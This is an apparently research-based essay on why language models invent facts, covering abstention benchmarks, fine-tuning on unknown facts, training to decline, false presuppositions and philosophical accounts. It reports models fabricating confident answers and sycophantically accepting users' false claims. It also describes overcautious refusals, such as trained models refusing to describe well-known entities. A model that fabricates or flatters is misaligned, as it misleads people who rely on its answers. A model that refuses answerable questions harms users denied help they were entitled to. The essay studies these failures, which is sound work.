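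*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is a broader test of 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. For example, a user asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Bigger models were hardly better at noticing such problems. Llama 3.1 abstained about as often with 8 billion parameters as with 405 billion.

Two models with extra training in reasoning, s1.1 and a version of DeepSeek R1, abstained 24 per cent less often, on average, than the models they were built from. They also abstained less in mathematics and science, where the extra training had made them more accurate. But both had learned by imitating other models' reasoning, not from rewards, so right-or-wrong scoring can't have directly caused the drop.

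Tülu 3, an open model, gives better evidence about rewards because its makers released a copy after each stage of post-training. Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention mostly improved as the model learned from example answers and from people's preferences between answers, then fell after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. On questions with missing information, however, abstention had already dropped sharply when the model learned from example answers.

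Letting a model reason for longer did not help much either. When s1.1 could use up to 4,096 tokens to reason instead of 512, it became more accurate, but it got no better at abstaining and sometimes got worse. Its reasoning often included doubts that its final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models register internally whether problems can be solved but fail to decline the ones that can't.

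Other results suggest that reasoning does not always reduce abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues got mixed results when they varied the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1, and more reasoning made GPT-OSS 20B somewhat less likely to invent locations in PhantomBench. Both models in the SimpleQA comparison reason before answering, yet one declined 52 per cent of the questions and the other 1 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that reasoning training must destroy abstention. The damage seems to depend on what developers reward rather than on reasoning itself.

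An instruction can partly restore a model's tendency to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a prompt describing the situations in which a model should not answer. Both ordinary and reasoning models then abstained more often on unanswerable questions, without declining many more answerable ones. The researchers doubt that this fixes the underlying problem, but the result suggests that the models could already recognise some of the questions they should have declined.

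### Example answers the model could not have known

Before any reinforcement learning, developers usually fine-tune a base model on example questions and answers. People or other models write these answers without checking which facts the base model has learned. If an example gives the birthplace of someone who never appeared in the model's earlier training data, the model can't retrieve that fact, so it can only learn to answer such questions by confidently naming a place. By 2023 several researchers, including John Schulman, then at OpenAI, had suggested that such examples teach models to make up facts.

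Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on a base version of Google's PaLM 2 in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They made questions from Wikidata, such as "Where is Benedict located?", and asked the model each one 170 times, using different sample questions and settings. If the model never gave the right answer, they classed the fact as unknown. They then varied the share of unknown facts in the fine-tuning data while keeping the total number of examples the same.

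The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If the team stopped training when performance on separate questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm, mainly because the model hadn't yet learned most of them. Longer training did more harm. When half the examples were unknown, accuracy on test questions fell from 43.0 per cent at the peak to 38.8 per cent after 50 passes.

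A simple formula described the results quite well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of examples that were known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that were unknown and learned)

Learning unknown facts lowered accuracy about as much as learning known facts raised it. When a model was fine-tuned on unknown facts alone, its accuracy on questions it had reliably answered before fine-tuning fell from a peak of 95.6 per cent to 55.8 per cent after 50 passes through the training data.

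Gekhman and colleagues also found a smaller drop in accuracy on question types absent from the fine-tuning data. They took this as a sign that the model had learned a general habit of giving unsupported answers. Their evidence is indirect, though, because they measured wrong answers to ordinary questions and did not test whether the model became more likely to answer questions about unfamiliar names.

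Kang and colleagues argued that when a model can't learn the right answers to unfamiliar training examples, it learns the best blind guess for them, meaning the spread of responses that would do best on those examples overall. It then gives the same kind of response to unfamiliar questions later. In one experiment, they arranged the training data so that the right answers to unfamiliar multiple-choice questions were split evenly between B and C. As test questions became less familiar, the model's answers moved towards the same split.

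They then did the same with trivia. A model fine-tuned on true answers to every question gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. When the team replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", the model gave more of those replies, rather than more wrong answers, as the test questions became less familiar. When the team spread the same number of "I don't know" replies over the data without regard to familiarity, the model declined just as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones. The training refusals therefore need to be attached to questions that are unfamiliar to the base model, and these differ for each base model.

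Later work has challenged the explanation from Gekhman's team. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on newer open models, with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Qwen 2.5 1.5B's accuracy on other facts it had known well peaked at 93 per cent, then fell to 78 per cent as it learned the unknown facts. When the training data contained only known facts, its accuracy ended at 96 per cent.

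They then fine-tuned models on made-up facts about two kinds of entity. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", which was described as being in Greece. Others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb42". Training on the realistic names made models give wrong answers about real cities such as Milan, while training on a million facts about codes did almost no damage. If the damage came from a general habit of answering, or from a lack of space to store new facts, the codes should have done as much harm as the names. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts about similar things. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) similarly reports that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

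This doesn't refute Kang and colleagues' explanation. Kaplan and colleagues counted wrong answers to questions that a model had once answered correctly, so their result explains how fine-tuning damages existing knowledge. Kang and colleagues explain what a model does when it never had the knowledge, which is closer to the case of invented birthdays and conferences.

The difference affects which remedies will work. Kaplan and colleagues nearly eliminated the damage by penalising the model for departing from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself. Accuracy on known facts fell by only about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. The penalty protects what a model already knows, but doesn't teach it to say "I don't know" about anything else.

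### Teaching a model to decline

Developers can use the pattern that Kang and colleagues found by putting refusals in the fine-tuning data. Gekhman and colleagues tried this with their half-unknown data, replacing the answer to every unknown question with "I don't know". The model then answered only 58.7 per cent of questions, but it got 61.8 per cent of those right, compared with 43.0 per cent when it answered every question. Out of 100 questions, it therefore got about 36 right instead of 43 and 22 wrong instead of 57, an exchange most users would probably accept. The benefit also lasted through long training, while the version trained without refusals became less accurate.

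Longer answers are harder to correct because one paragraph may mix known and unknown facts. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, removed the unknown claims from example answers before fine-tuning. For each claim, they asked the base model five questions, twice each. They kept the claim if at least two questions got a correct answer and no more than two got a contradictory one. Another model then rewrote the example without the rejected claims, or turned it into a refusal if too little was left.

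They applied this to 3,468 example conversations and compared it with other ways of preparing the same data. The table shows the results when versions of Qwen 3 4B wrote biographies of 500 people with Wikipedia pages. The number of unsupported claims is estimated from the other figures.

| Fine-tuning data | People refused | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
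| Original answers | 4 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 36.0% |
| Base model's own answers | 6 | 5,066 | 9,800 | 34.0% |
| Claims with low model probability removed | 3 | 5,043 | 6,100 | 45.1% |
| Claims the model could not recall removed | 252 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 56.2% |

The strictest method removed more than three-quarters of the unsupported claims but also half of the supported ones. Most of that loss came from the model refusing to write about half the people, since the biographies it did write still had about ten supported claims each. Nearly all the refusals concerned people about whom the ordinary version had invented things. But on a more varied set of 500 entities, the model also refused to describe some well-known ones.

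Removing only the claims to which the base model gave a low probability seems to be a better trade-off. It eliminated about a third of the unsupported claims, with almost no loss of supported claims or increase in refusals. But most of the claims in these biographies were still unsupported, so it would not be enough for anyone who needs to rely on them. Using the base model's own answers as examples did not help, presumably because those answers already contained invented claims.

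Reinforcement learning can also reward refusals. Song and colleagues replaced 10 per cent of their mathematics training problems with unanswerable versions and gave a point for "I don't know" only on those. Qwen 2.5 7B's refusal rate on unanswerable word problems rose from 1 to 81 per cent. Its accuracy fell from 90 to 88 per cent on ordinary school problems and from 55 to 47 per cent on problems from a harder competition. The smallest model hardly learned to decline unanswerable word problems until 30 per cent of the training problems were unanswerable. When half were unanswerable, Qwen 2.5 7B's average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55 to 45 per cent.

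The same training raised the model's refusal rate on unanswerable factual questions from 1 to 94 per cent, which Song and colleagues take as evidence that it had learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge. The test can't establish this, because all the answerable questions were mathematical or scientific problems. A model that had learned to refuse all general factual questions would have done just as well. We therefore don't know how often the trained model refuses factual questions it could answer, such as those about birthdays and capital cities.

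The second version of the method from Kang's team and TruthRL (2025) both score right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, so questions don't have to be labelled as unanswerable. The penalty sets a level of confidence below which the model should decline. A single level will be wrong for many users, because a doctor might want the model to decline in cases where a pub quiz player would want an answer. For example, if a model is 50 per cent sure of each of its answers to 100 questions, it should decline all of them under Kang's scoring, which avoids 50 errors but also withholds 50 right answers.

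Another approach is to reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Mehul Damani and colleagues propose a method called RLCR, in which the model gives an answer and an estimate q of the probability that the answer is right. The reward is 1 − (1 − q)² if the answer is right and −q² if it is wrong. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is 2pq − q², which is highest when q equals p. Overstating or understating confidence therefore lowers the expected reward.

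This scoring never requires the model to withhold an answer that might be right. But it still rewards a guess with any chance of success, as long as the model states how unlikely the guess is to be right. Kalai and colleagues point out that stated probabilities can sound unnatural, as in "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th." Most people would rather be told that the model does not know.

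## Why do models go along with a question about something unreal?

Models are quick to answer partly because scoring favours guesses, but the wording of a question matters too. In PhantomBench, models often denied that an invented thing existed when asked directly, yet described it when a question assumed it existed. People also go along with false assumptions, and philosophers and psychologists have studied why.

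### What a question takes for granted

The question "When was Methods in Intelligent Human founded?" presupposes that a conference by that name exists. The claim that it was founded in 1998 and the denial of that claim both presuppose the same thing, so someone who replies "Not in 1998" has still accepted that the conference exists.

The sentence "The king of France is wise" presupposes that France has a king. In 1950 the philosopher P. F. Strawson argued that when such a presupposition is false, the question of whether the sentence is true does not arise. (A later section covers whether he was right.) A question with a false presupposition similarly has no direct answer. *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) adopts Jerrold Kaplan's 1978 proposal to respond by denying the presupposition, for example by saying "There is no such conference."

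Robert Stalnaker attributed presuppositions to speakers rather than sentences. On his account, a speaker presupposes whatever she expects to be in the common ground, the information that everyone in the conversation treats as shared. In "Scorekeeping in a Language Game" (1979), David Lewis observed that when a presupposition is missing from the common ground, listeners usually add it without comment, which he called accommodation. If a new colleague says "My sister's train is late", nobody stops her to establish that she has a sister. Listeners would not so readily accept that she has a spaceship if she said "My spaceship is double-parked".

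Going along with a question's assumption is usually sensible, because people tend to know whether the things they mention exist. A question about an unfamiliar conference is therefore some evidence that the conference exists. The wording of a question also doesn't show whether its assumption is true. *What Makes a Good Query?* (2026) includes a rubric for spotting presuppositions, which flags "Who is the king of France now?" but not "Who wrote Pride and Prejudice?" Both questions assume that something exists, and telling which assumption is worth challenging requires knowledge of France and of English novels.

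But accommodation can't fully explain invented answers. Someone who accepts that a colleague has a sister does not make up the sister's birthday. A model could likewise treat a conference as real but answer "I don't know" when asked for its date. Jung and Gonen found replies of this kind and counted them as abstentions. Llama 3.1 8B treated invented terms as real in 14 per cent of its answers about whether they existed, but answered fewer than 1 per cent of the questions about when they originated. Treating an unreal thing as real and inventing a fact about it are therefore separate failures, and a model can make the first without the second.

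### Questions with a false assumption

False assumptions are common in ordinary questions. Yu and colleagues collected about 8,400 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and had annotators compare each one with its most popular reply. About a quarter contained a false assumption. One person asked how power plants store current, which they don't do. In a sample of 50 questions with false assumptions, only 6 per cent assumed that something existed when it didn't. Most of the others were mistaken about real things.

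Detecting these assumptions was hard for the systems of 2022. A classifier that read only the question scored 67 out of 100, and one that also retrieved Wikipedia passages did no better, mostly because it retrieved the wrong passages. People who could search the web scored 71, or 85 when they also saw the popular reply. Nearly half of the errors people made without the reply were disagreements about what the question assumed or whether it mattered.

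In medicine, a false assumption may be a single term in a patient's notes. For *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 fictional cases, each with one invented test, sign or disease, and gave them to six models. They counted a response as a hallucination if it elaborated on the invented detail. In one example from HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* (2025), a chatbot described "Helkand Disease" as a rare genetic disorder that causes diarrhoea and poor absorption of food.

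The hallucination rates ranged from 50 to 82 per cent. A cautionary prompt lowered the average from 66 to 44 per cent, and the rate for GPT-4o, the best model, from 53 to 23 per cent. Removing the randomness from the choice of tokens made no significant difference, so even the models' most probable replies often contained these errors.

The prompt warned the models that a detail might be wrong and, according to HealthDay, also told them to use only clinically validated information and to admit uncertainty. It may have worked partly by making "I don't know" an acceptable reply. Every case contained an invented detail, so the results don't show whether the prompt also made models doubt real diseases. The rates also count very different errors equally. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, make this point about dentistry, where a clinician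 would use an invented citation differently from an invented treatment protocol.

Models that reason before answering are somewhat better at rejecting false claims. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) tested models on about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. They phrased each claim in five ways, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations supporting the claim. The table shows the percentage of true claims the models agreed with and the percentage of false claims they disagreed with, averaged over the five versions.

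| Model | False claims, little or no reasoning | False claims, more reasoning | True claims, little or no reasoning | True claims, more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 45.1 | 58.1 | 64.2 | 75.1 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 54.7 | 67.2 | 76.8 | 69.8 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 63.3 | 68.3 | 74.3 | 74.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.6 | 73.2 | 70.4 | 82.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6 | 73.7 | 87.2 | 86.2 |

Even with reasoning, the models failed to challenge between 26 and 42 per cent of the false claims, and between 37 and 70 per cent in the most insistent version. Reasoning also made Qwen 3 8B better on false claims but worse on true ones, which suggests that it partly made the model more likely to disagree with everything.

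Checking every assumption has a similar drawback. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) describes a method in which a model lists a question's presuppositions and labels each one true or false. It reports that weak checking makes answers to ordinary questions worse. For example, a checker that doesn't recognise an obscure festival may wrongly tell someone who attended it that it doesn't exist.

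### How one false sentence leads to the next

A model's own words become part of the context for its next ones. Suppose it begins a reply about a nonexistent conference with "Methods in Intelligent Human was first held in". The next token will almost certainly be part of a date or a place, because few texts break off there to say that the event never happened. Once the model has written "Kyoto in 1998", a Japanese founder becomes more probable than a Brazilian one. The details therefore tend to agree with one another, which makes the account more convincing even though none of them has any support.

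Sathyanathan and colleagues saw this in the written reasoning of GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B. They read 240 responses in which the models had supported false claims. The reasoning expressed some uncertainty in 57 per cent of the responses. In 82 per cent of those uncertain responses, the model then made small errors while gathering evidence and built on them until it reached a confident false conclusion. They suggest that models backtrack less readily from a false fact than from a mistake in mathematics, where a wrong step is easier to detect.

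A reply's first words only partly determine whether the model answers, though. When Kazei made Qwen 3 1.7B begin its replies like refusals, most of the replies still went on to answer the question. The question also stays in the context and continues to imply that there is something to describe.

### Moses and the ark

People make a similar mistake when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many answer "two", although they know that Noah built the ark. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, review the research on this illusion. In the original experiments, Erickson and Mattson told participants that some questions might be unanswerable, but participants still gave the expected answer to 52 per cent of the distorted ones.

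One explanation is that people notice the slip but politely answer the question they think the experimenter meant. To test this, Speckmann and Unkelbach gave 98 students a multiple-choice quiz in which "can't say" was always an option, and told them it was the correct answer to unanswerable questions. The students still gave the "Moses" answer to 49 per cent of the distorted questions. Some of these errors were probably due to ignorance, since a separate group of students could supply the right name or term only 70 per cent of the time.

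Paying students for accuracy made little difference in two further experiments. Some students could earn up to €12 for right answers and lost money for wrong ones. They gave the "Moses" answer to an average of 7.8 out of 20 distorted questions, compared with 8.9 for students who were not paid by results. The paid students chose "don't know" more often but did not give significantly more correct answers, so the penalties made them more cautious but not much better at noticing the false assumption.

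Speckmann and Unkelbach favour an explanation called partial matching, in which people compare only some parts of a question with what they remember and answer once enough of it fits. Moses, like Noah, is a bearded Old Testament leader, so he fits well enough. When Erickson and Mattson asked about Nixon instead, the illusion disappeared.

Something like partial matching may happen in language models. Claude credited Karpathy with a famous paper in his own field, and Sun and colleagues found that fragments of a prompt could pull a model towards a false answer. Early models had trouble with Moses-type questions. *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (2023) tested GPT-3 on trick questions, such as where whales have their gills, and reports that the biases had disappeared in GPT-4. The later medical results show that this improvement did not extend to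 every false assumption.

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) uses the Moses illusion to warn against reading too much into isolated failures. People who miss the error in the Moses question can still tell Moses from Noah, and a model that fails on one wording may likewise still have the relevant ability. This warning is fair for questions where the model has the knowledge but fails to use it.

The comparison is weaker for invented names. A person who misses the slip about Moses knows the true story and correctly answers a slightly different question. There is no true story about Methods in Intelligent Human, and "Kyoto" isn't the right answer to any similar question.

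### People who claim to know invented things

Overclaiming, or claiming to know things that do not exist, seems closer to what models do. In 2003, Delroy Paulhus and colleagues developed a test for it in which people said how familiar they were with a list of items, a fifth of which were invented. Someone who claims to know 90 per cent of the real items and 50 per cent of the invented ones may know no more than someone who claims 50 and 10 per cent. The gap is 40 points for both, but the first person is much readier to say yes. Paulhus and colleagues used this kind of comparison to separate knowledge from exaggeration, and found that narcissists exaggerated more than other people.

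*Bullshitters. Who Are They and What Do We Know about Their Lives?* (Jerrim, Parker and Shure, 2019) used answers to the OECD's PISA survey from 40,550 teenagers in nine English-speaking countries. The survey asked how well they knew each of 16 mathematical concepts, three of which were invented: "proper number", "subjunctive scaling" and "declarative fraction". Boys claimed more knowledge of the invented concepts than girls did, and richer teenagers claimed more than poorer ones. The teenagers who overclaimed most were also more confident that they could solve real problems, even among teenagers with similar test results.

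Some of these answers may have been honest mistakes. "Proper number" sounds like "proper fraction", a real term most of the teenagers would have seen at school. Models may make the same kind of mistake with names built from familiar parts.

The motives are different. People often overclaim to look clever. The PISA answers were anonymous, and Shure points out in Inverse's *An Alarming Contributor to the Wage Gap?* that the teenagers had no clear reason to pretend. But they may have exaggerated out of habit, or to keep up a flattering view of themselves. We have no good evidence that a language model has a reputation or self-image to protect.

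The teenagers and the models also fail at different questions. The teenagers overclaimed when the survey asked whether they knew a concept. Models are often fairly reliable when asked directly whether something exists, but fail when asked to describe it. The survey didn't ask the teenagers to explain subjunctive scaling. Many of them would presumably have given up if it had, whereas a model starts to produce its most detailed inventions when asked for an explanation.

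### What kind of act is the answer?

If a person gave the founding year of a conference she had never heard of, we would wonder whether she was lying, bluffing or confused. Philosophers and computer scientists have suggested several ways to understand the same behaviour in a model. A good account should fit the facts that models often deny that a thing exists when asked directly, and that many show internal signs that a name is unfamiliar while they answer questions about it.

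Timothy Williamson argues in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that you should assert something only if you know it. This would explain why "How do you know?" is a fair challenge to almost any statement, and why it is odd to say "It's raining, but I don't know that it is." It would also explain why you shouldn't tell a friend that her lottery ticket has lost before you hear the result, even though it almost certainly has. A model that guessed Kalai's birthday correctly would still have broken this rule.

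Many philosophers think that Williamson's rule is too strict and that a reasonable belief is enough, but an invented founding year fails that test too. A more serious objection is that a model might not assert anything. Asserting something means taking responsibility for it, and a model can't be held responsible as a person can. If it makes no assertions, it breaks no rule of assertion. But readers rely on its sentences as they would on assertions, and the company that sells the model can be held responsible for them, so the rule still seems a reasonable standard for the output. The rule explains what is wrong with an invented answer but not why a model gives one, so it accounts for neither of the two facts.

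**Bullshit.** Harry Frankfurt distinguished the liar, who cares what the truth is because she wants to hide it, from the bullshitter, who does not care whether what she says is true. In "ChatGPT is Bullshit" (2024), Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater apply this distinction to language models. They call speech produced without concern for truth "soft" bullshit, and "hard" bullshit if it is also meant to mislead the audience about the speaker's aims. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, since its purpose is to write text that looks human.

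Indifference to truth fits the first fact quite well. A model that aims only at a plausible reply may deny the conference in one conversation and give its founding year in another, because each reply suits its question. The bullshit reading also fits what we know about people. Jerrim and colleagues cite experiments by John Petrocelli showing that people bullshit more when they feel obliged to have an opinion and when they expect to get away with it. Tests that give no credit for "I don't know" put a model in a similar position.

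The second fact is harder to reconcile with this reading. Ferrando and colleagues could change whether a model declined to answer by changing its signals of familiarity, and post-training often rewards correct answers. Such a system is not wholly indifferent to whether it has the facts. Hicks and his co-authors could reply that familiarity is not truth, and that rewarding a model for correct answers does not make it care about them. They may be right, but then a very accurate model would also be a bullshitter, and the word would no longer help explain why some models invent much more than others.

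In "Role Play with Large Language Models" (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed thinking of a chatbot as playing a character, usually a helpful and knowledgeable assistant. Such a character would normally give a year if asked when a conference was founded, but might well express doubt if asked whether an odd-sounding conference exists. The chatbot could give the year without knowing it, just as an actor playing a doctor can recite a diagnosis without knowing any medicine.

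Claude 3.5 Haiku's answers about Michael Batkin support this account. The model declined to name his sport in a chat, which called for a more careful character, but invented one outside a chat, even though his name was equally unfamiliar in both cases.

The usual objection to role play is that it can explain any answer, since a model that invents a disease can be said to play a confident doctor, and one that declines, a cautious doctor. The idea is more useful when it can be tested, and Shanahan and his co-authors suggest doing this by asking a model the same question many times. An assistant that is sincerely misinformed should repeat the same error, while one that is making things up should keep changing its answer, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday.

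**Confabulation.** Comparing models to patients who confabulate captures how easily a detailed answer can come out where a memory is missing. But the patients have a damaged memory, while a model that invents a founding year may be working exactly as its training shaped it. The comparison also has trouble explaining why a model often drops its claim when the question is asked another way, since a patient who sincerely believes her story should not. The internal signs of unfamiliarity are less of a problem for the comparison, because a signal in a middle layer need not affect the output, and in the Bielik models it hardly ever did.

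**Pleasing the user.** Models sometimes agree with users who are wrong, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Sathyanathan and colleagues suspect it in their results because the models agreed more often when the user presupposed the claim more strongly, whether or not the claim was true. Sycophancy would also explain why a model denies that an invented thing exists when the question is neutral but accepts it when the user seems to believe in it.

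The experiment doesn't isolate sycophancy as the cause, because the two most insistent versions asked for an article that supported the claim. A model that wrote one may have been following instructions. Sycophancy is also a poor explanation for answers about invented conferences. Someone who asks when a conference was founded usually wants to know, and would not be pleased to learn later that the answer was made up. When Claude gave Batkin a sport, the text contained no user to please.

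An experiment could vary what the user seems to want while keeping the presupposition the same. One user might ask when a nonexistent conference was founded and mention that she has already booked her flight, while another asks the same question but adds that she suspects the conference is a scam. If models invent dates for the first user much more often than for the second, a tendency to please is probably part of the cause. But the scam remark also gives the model a reason to doubt that the conference exists, so a third user should raise the same doubt and make clear that she hopes she is wrong.

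## Can text alone teach what a word is about, or is experience needed?

A base model learns words from other words. It has never attended a conference, tasted a pineapple or met Adam Kalai. A long tradition in philosophy holds that a speaker's words can be about things only if the speaker has had suitable experiences. If that is right, the words of a model trained only on text have no grounding, whether they name real things or invented ones.

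### Concepts from experience

Concept empiricism is the view that all concepts come from experience. David Hume gave the classic version in 1739. He divided the contents of the mind into impressions, such as the taste of a pineapple as you eat it, and ideas, which are fainter copies, such as your memory of the taste. According to his copy principle, every simple idea comes from an impression that it resembles, so someone who has never tasted a pineapple can't have the idea of its taste. Complex ideas combine simple ones, so someone who has seen gold and a mountain can imagine a golden mountain, even though none exists.

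Hume also used the principle as a test. If a philosopher's term seems empty, we should ask which impression its idea came from, and if we can't find one, the term probably has no meaning. He admitted one exception to the principle, which is that a person who had seen every shade of blue but one could probably imagine the missing shade from its neighbours. That exception doesn't help a text-only model much, since it has seen no shades.

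In 1912 Bertrand Russell distinguished acquaintance, direct awareness of something such as a patch of colour, from knowledge by description. Nobody alive has met Julius Caesar, but we can think about him as the founder of the Roman Empire. But Russell held that we can understand a statement only if we are acquainted with everything it is ultimately made of. A book can tell you what a pineapple is like because you already know what "sweet" and "yellow" stand for. On this view, a text-only model would have no such acquaintance to build on.

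### Learning from a dictionary

Harnad's puzzle about learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary also applies to computers. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how the meaning of a computer's symbols could belong to the system itself and not be "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". The "7" on a calculator's screen means seven to us, but that seems to be because we read it that way.

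*Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) concludes that at least some words must get their meaning from something other than definitions, probably the senses and action. Definitions can then supply the meanings of the other words.

In Harnad's example, a child who can recognise horses and stripes by sight could learn the word "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes" and then pick out a zebra at first sight. He proposed that a neural network should learn to sort sensory input into categories such as horses and stripes, whose names would become the basic symbols from which all others are built.

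As Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, Harnad was criticising only symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols according to explicit rules. His claim was therefore narrower than that of John Searle, whose Chinese room argument of 1980 had a similar form. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, and concluded that no program could understand language just by running. A language model works with vectors instead of dictionary entries, but it learns them from text, which raises a similar question about what connects the vectors to the world.

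Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, replies that symbols and meaning were never completely separate. Even a simple program has to identify each symbol and its position before it can apply a rule, and he counts this as a minimal kind of meaning. But that seems too little to solve Harnad's problem, since a program could recognise the character for "horse" every time without any connection to horses.

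### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this line of thought to language models in a 2020 paper, "Climbing towards NLU". Their argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, especially what the speaker intends to communicate.
2. A model trained only to predict text has access only to form.
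3. Nobody can work out how form relates to things outside language by studying form alone.
4. Such a model therefore can't learn meaning.

To support the third step, they imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It can't see the islands and knows no English, but it becomes excellent at predicting B's replies. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

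The octopus manages small talk well. Then A invents a catapult for coconuts, sends instructions for building one, and asks what B thinks of it. The octopus doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, but it may get away with praising the idea the way B has praised earlier ones. Finally, a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to defend herself. The octopus can't give her any useful advice.

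The bear example is less convincing now than it was in 2020. The octopus fails because A and B had never discussed bears. If they had often exchanged advice about bears and sticks, the octopus might have been able to help A. Language models have learned from a great deal of text about bears, and current chatbots usually give sensible advice. Bender and Koller could reply that useful advice shows only good prediction and that the words still have no connection to bears. That may be true, but then the octopus's failure is no longer evidence for the third step. The step would rest only on the intuition that prediction can never amount to meaning, which is the point in dispute.

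The catapult example is more relevant to invented facts. A human impostor who had handled plenty of coconuts could also cut the cable and tell A that the catapult worked perfectly without having built one. Knowing what a coconut is would not give the octopus a test result to report either.

### Meaning from the relations between concepts

In "Meaning without reference in large language models" (2022), Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reject the first step of the argument. They favour the theory that a concept gets its meaning from how it relates to other concepts (its conceptual role). To understand "uncle", for example, you need to know that an uncle is usually the brother of a parent and that an uncle's child is a cousin, but you don't need to have met one. They argue that language models probably capture important parts of meaning in this way. They add that we can't rule this out from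 a model's training data or training goal, because what matters is how its internal states relate to one another.

Their view works well for words such as "justice" and "therefore", which don't stand for anything we could point to. It also explains how we can understand "unicorn". But it doesn't explain what makes "Kalai" a name for one particular man, and even the title of their paper more or less implies this. A rich conceptual role also doesn't show that a thing exists, since "unicorn" has one too.

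### Thinking without senses

Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, considers a simpler argument, that language models have no genuine thoughts because genuine thought requires senses and they have none. He thinks genuine thought doesn't require senses, and defends this by describing a "pure thinker", a being that has never had any senses or even mental images. Avicenna described a similar being in the eleventh century, a floating man who comes into existence fully formed in empty space and sees and feels nothing, but still knows that he exists.

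It seems conceivable to Chalmers that a pure thinker, one without senses, could judge that one plus one is two and go on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. He assumes that whatever seems conceivable is possible unless we find a specific reason to think otherwise. He looks for such a reason in theories that connect thought to the senses, the body or the environment. In each case, he finds it plausible that some thoughts depend on these things, but not that all thoughts do. The concept of red may depend on seeing red, but there is little reason to think that the concept of two depends on seeing anything.

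The argument is most doubtful where it moves from what we can conceive to what is possible. We can imagine water without hydrogen, but chemistry shows that water can't exist without it. Chalmers accepts that thought might likewise have a hidden nature that involves the senses, but he sees no good candidate for one. If he is right, a system could think without senses, but he doesn't claim that any language model thinks.

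Chalmers also accepts that a pure thinker would miss a lot. It couldn't fully grasp concepts like red, loud or painful, and perhaps not walking or dancing. He compares it to Mary, who in a well-known thought experiment has learned everything about colour in a black-and-white room but has never seen red. Like her, the thinker might know how red relates to orange and blue without knowing what red looks like.

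A pure thinker that could also read and write would do better. If it received enough sentences like "Obama is from Hawaii", Chalmers thinks it could come to think about Obama himself, because the people who wrote those sentences already used the name for him. (The next section asks whether a name can pass on its referent in this way.)

### What a model can learn from text

Some of this dispute can be tested. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* suggests comparing text-only models with systems that also have other kinds of input, to see whether they learn different things about a concept. If we can't find any differences, it is hard to claim that grounding matters for that concept.

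In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small model, Othello-GPT, on lists of legal moves in Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs and flip their opponent's. The model never saw a board or the rules, yet the team could use probes to tell from its hidden state whether each square was empty or held a black or white disc. When they edited the hidden state to describe a different board, the model predicted moves that were legal on the new board. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that the model used a simpler representation than the first team had assumed. It recorded whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than whether it was black or white.

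In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found something similar in Llama 2, which had learned from ordinary text. When the model processed the name of a place, a simple probe could estimate the place's latitude and longitude from the model's hidden state. Other probes could estimate when historical figures lived and when works of art appeared.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that text teaches a model only which words go together. But Othello is an unusually favourable case, because the list of moves fully determines the board, while ordinary text leaves out most of the world and contains errors. The researchers also supplied the coordinates that the probes for places learned from, and so determined which direction in the hidden state counted as north. And a map in a model need not be of a real place, since a long series of fantasy novels with a consistent geography could presumably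 produce one too.

Text even carries some information about colour. Chalmers reports that Ellie Pavlick and colleagues found that text-only models arrange colours and spatial directions in almost the same pattern as models that also learn from images. In both, for example, orange should be closer to red than to blue. *Language writ large* holds that models completely lack sensorimotor grounding, and suggests that they still do so well because human language has built-in constraints, which become apparent in very large amounts of text.

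### Recognising a feature and using it
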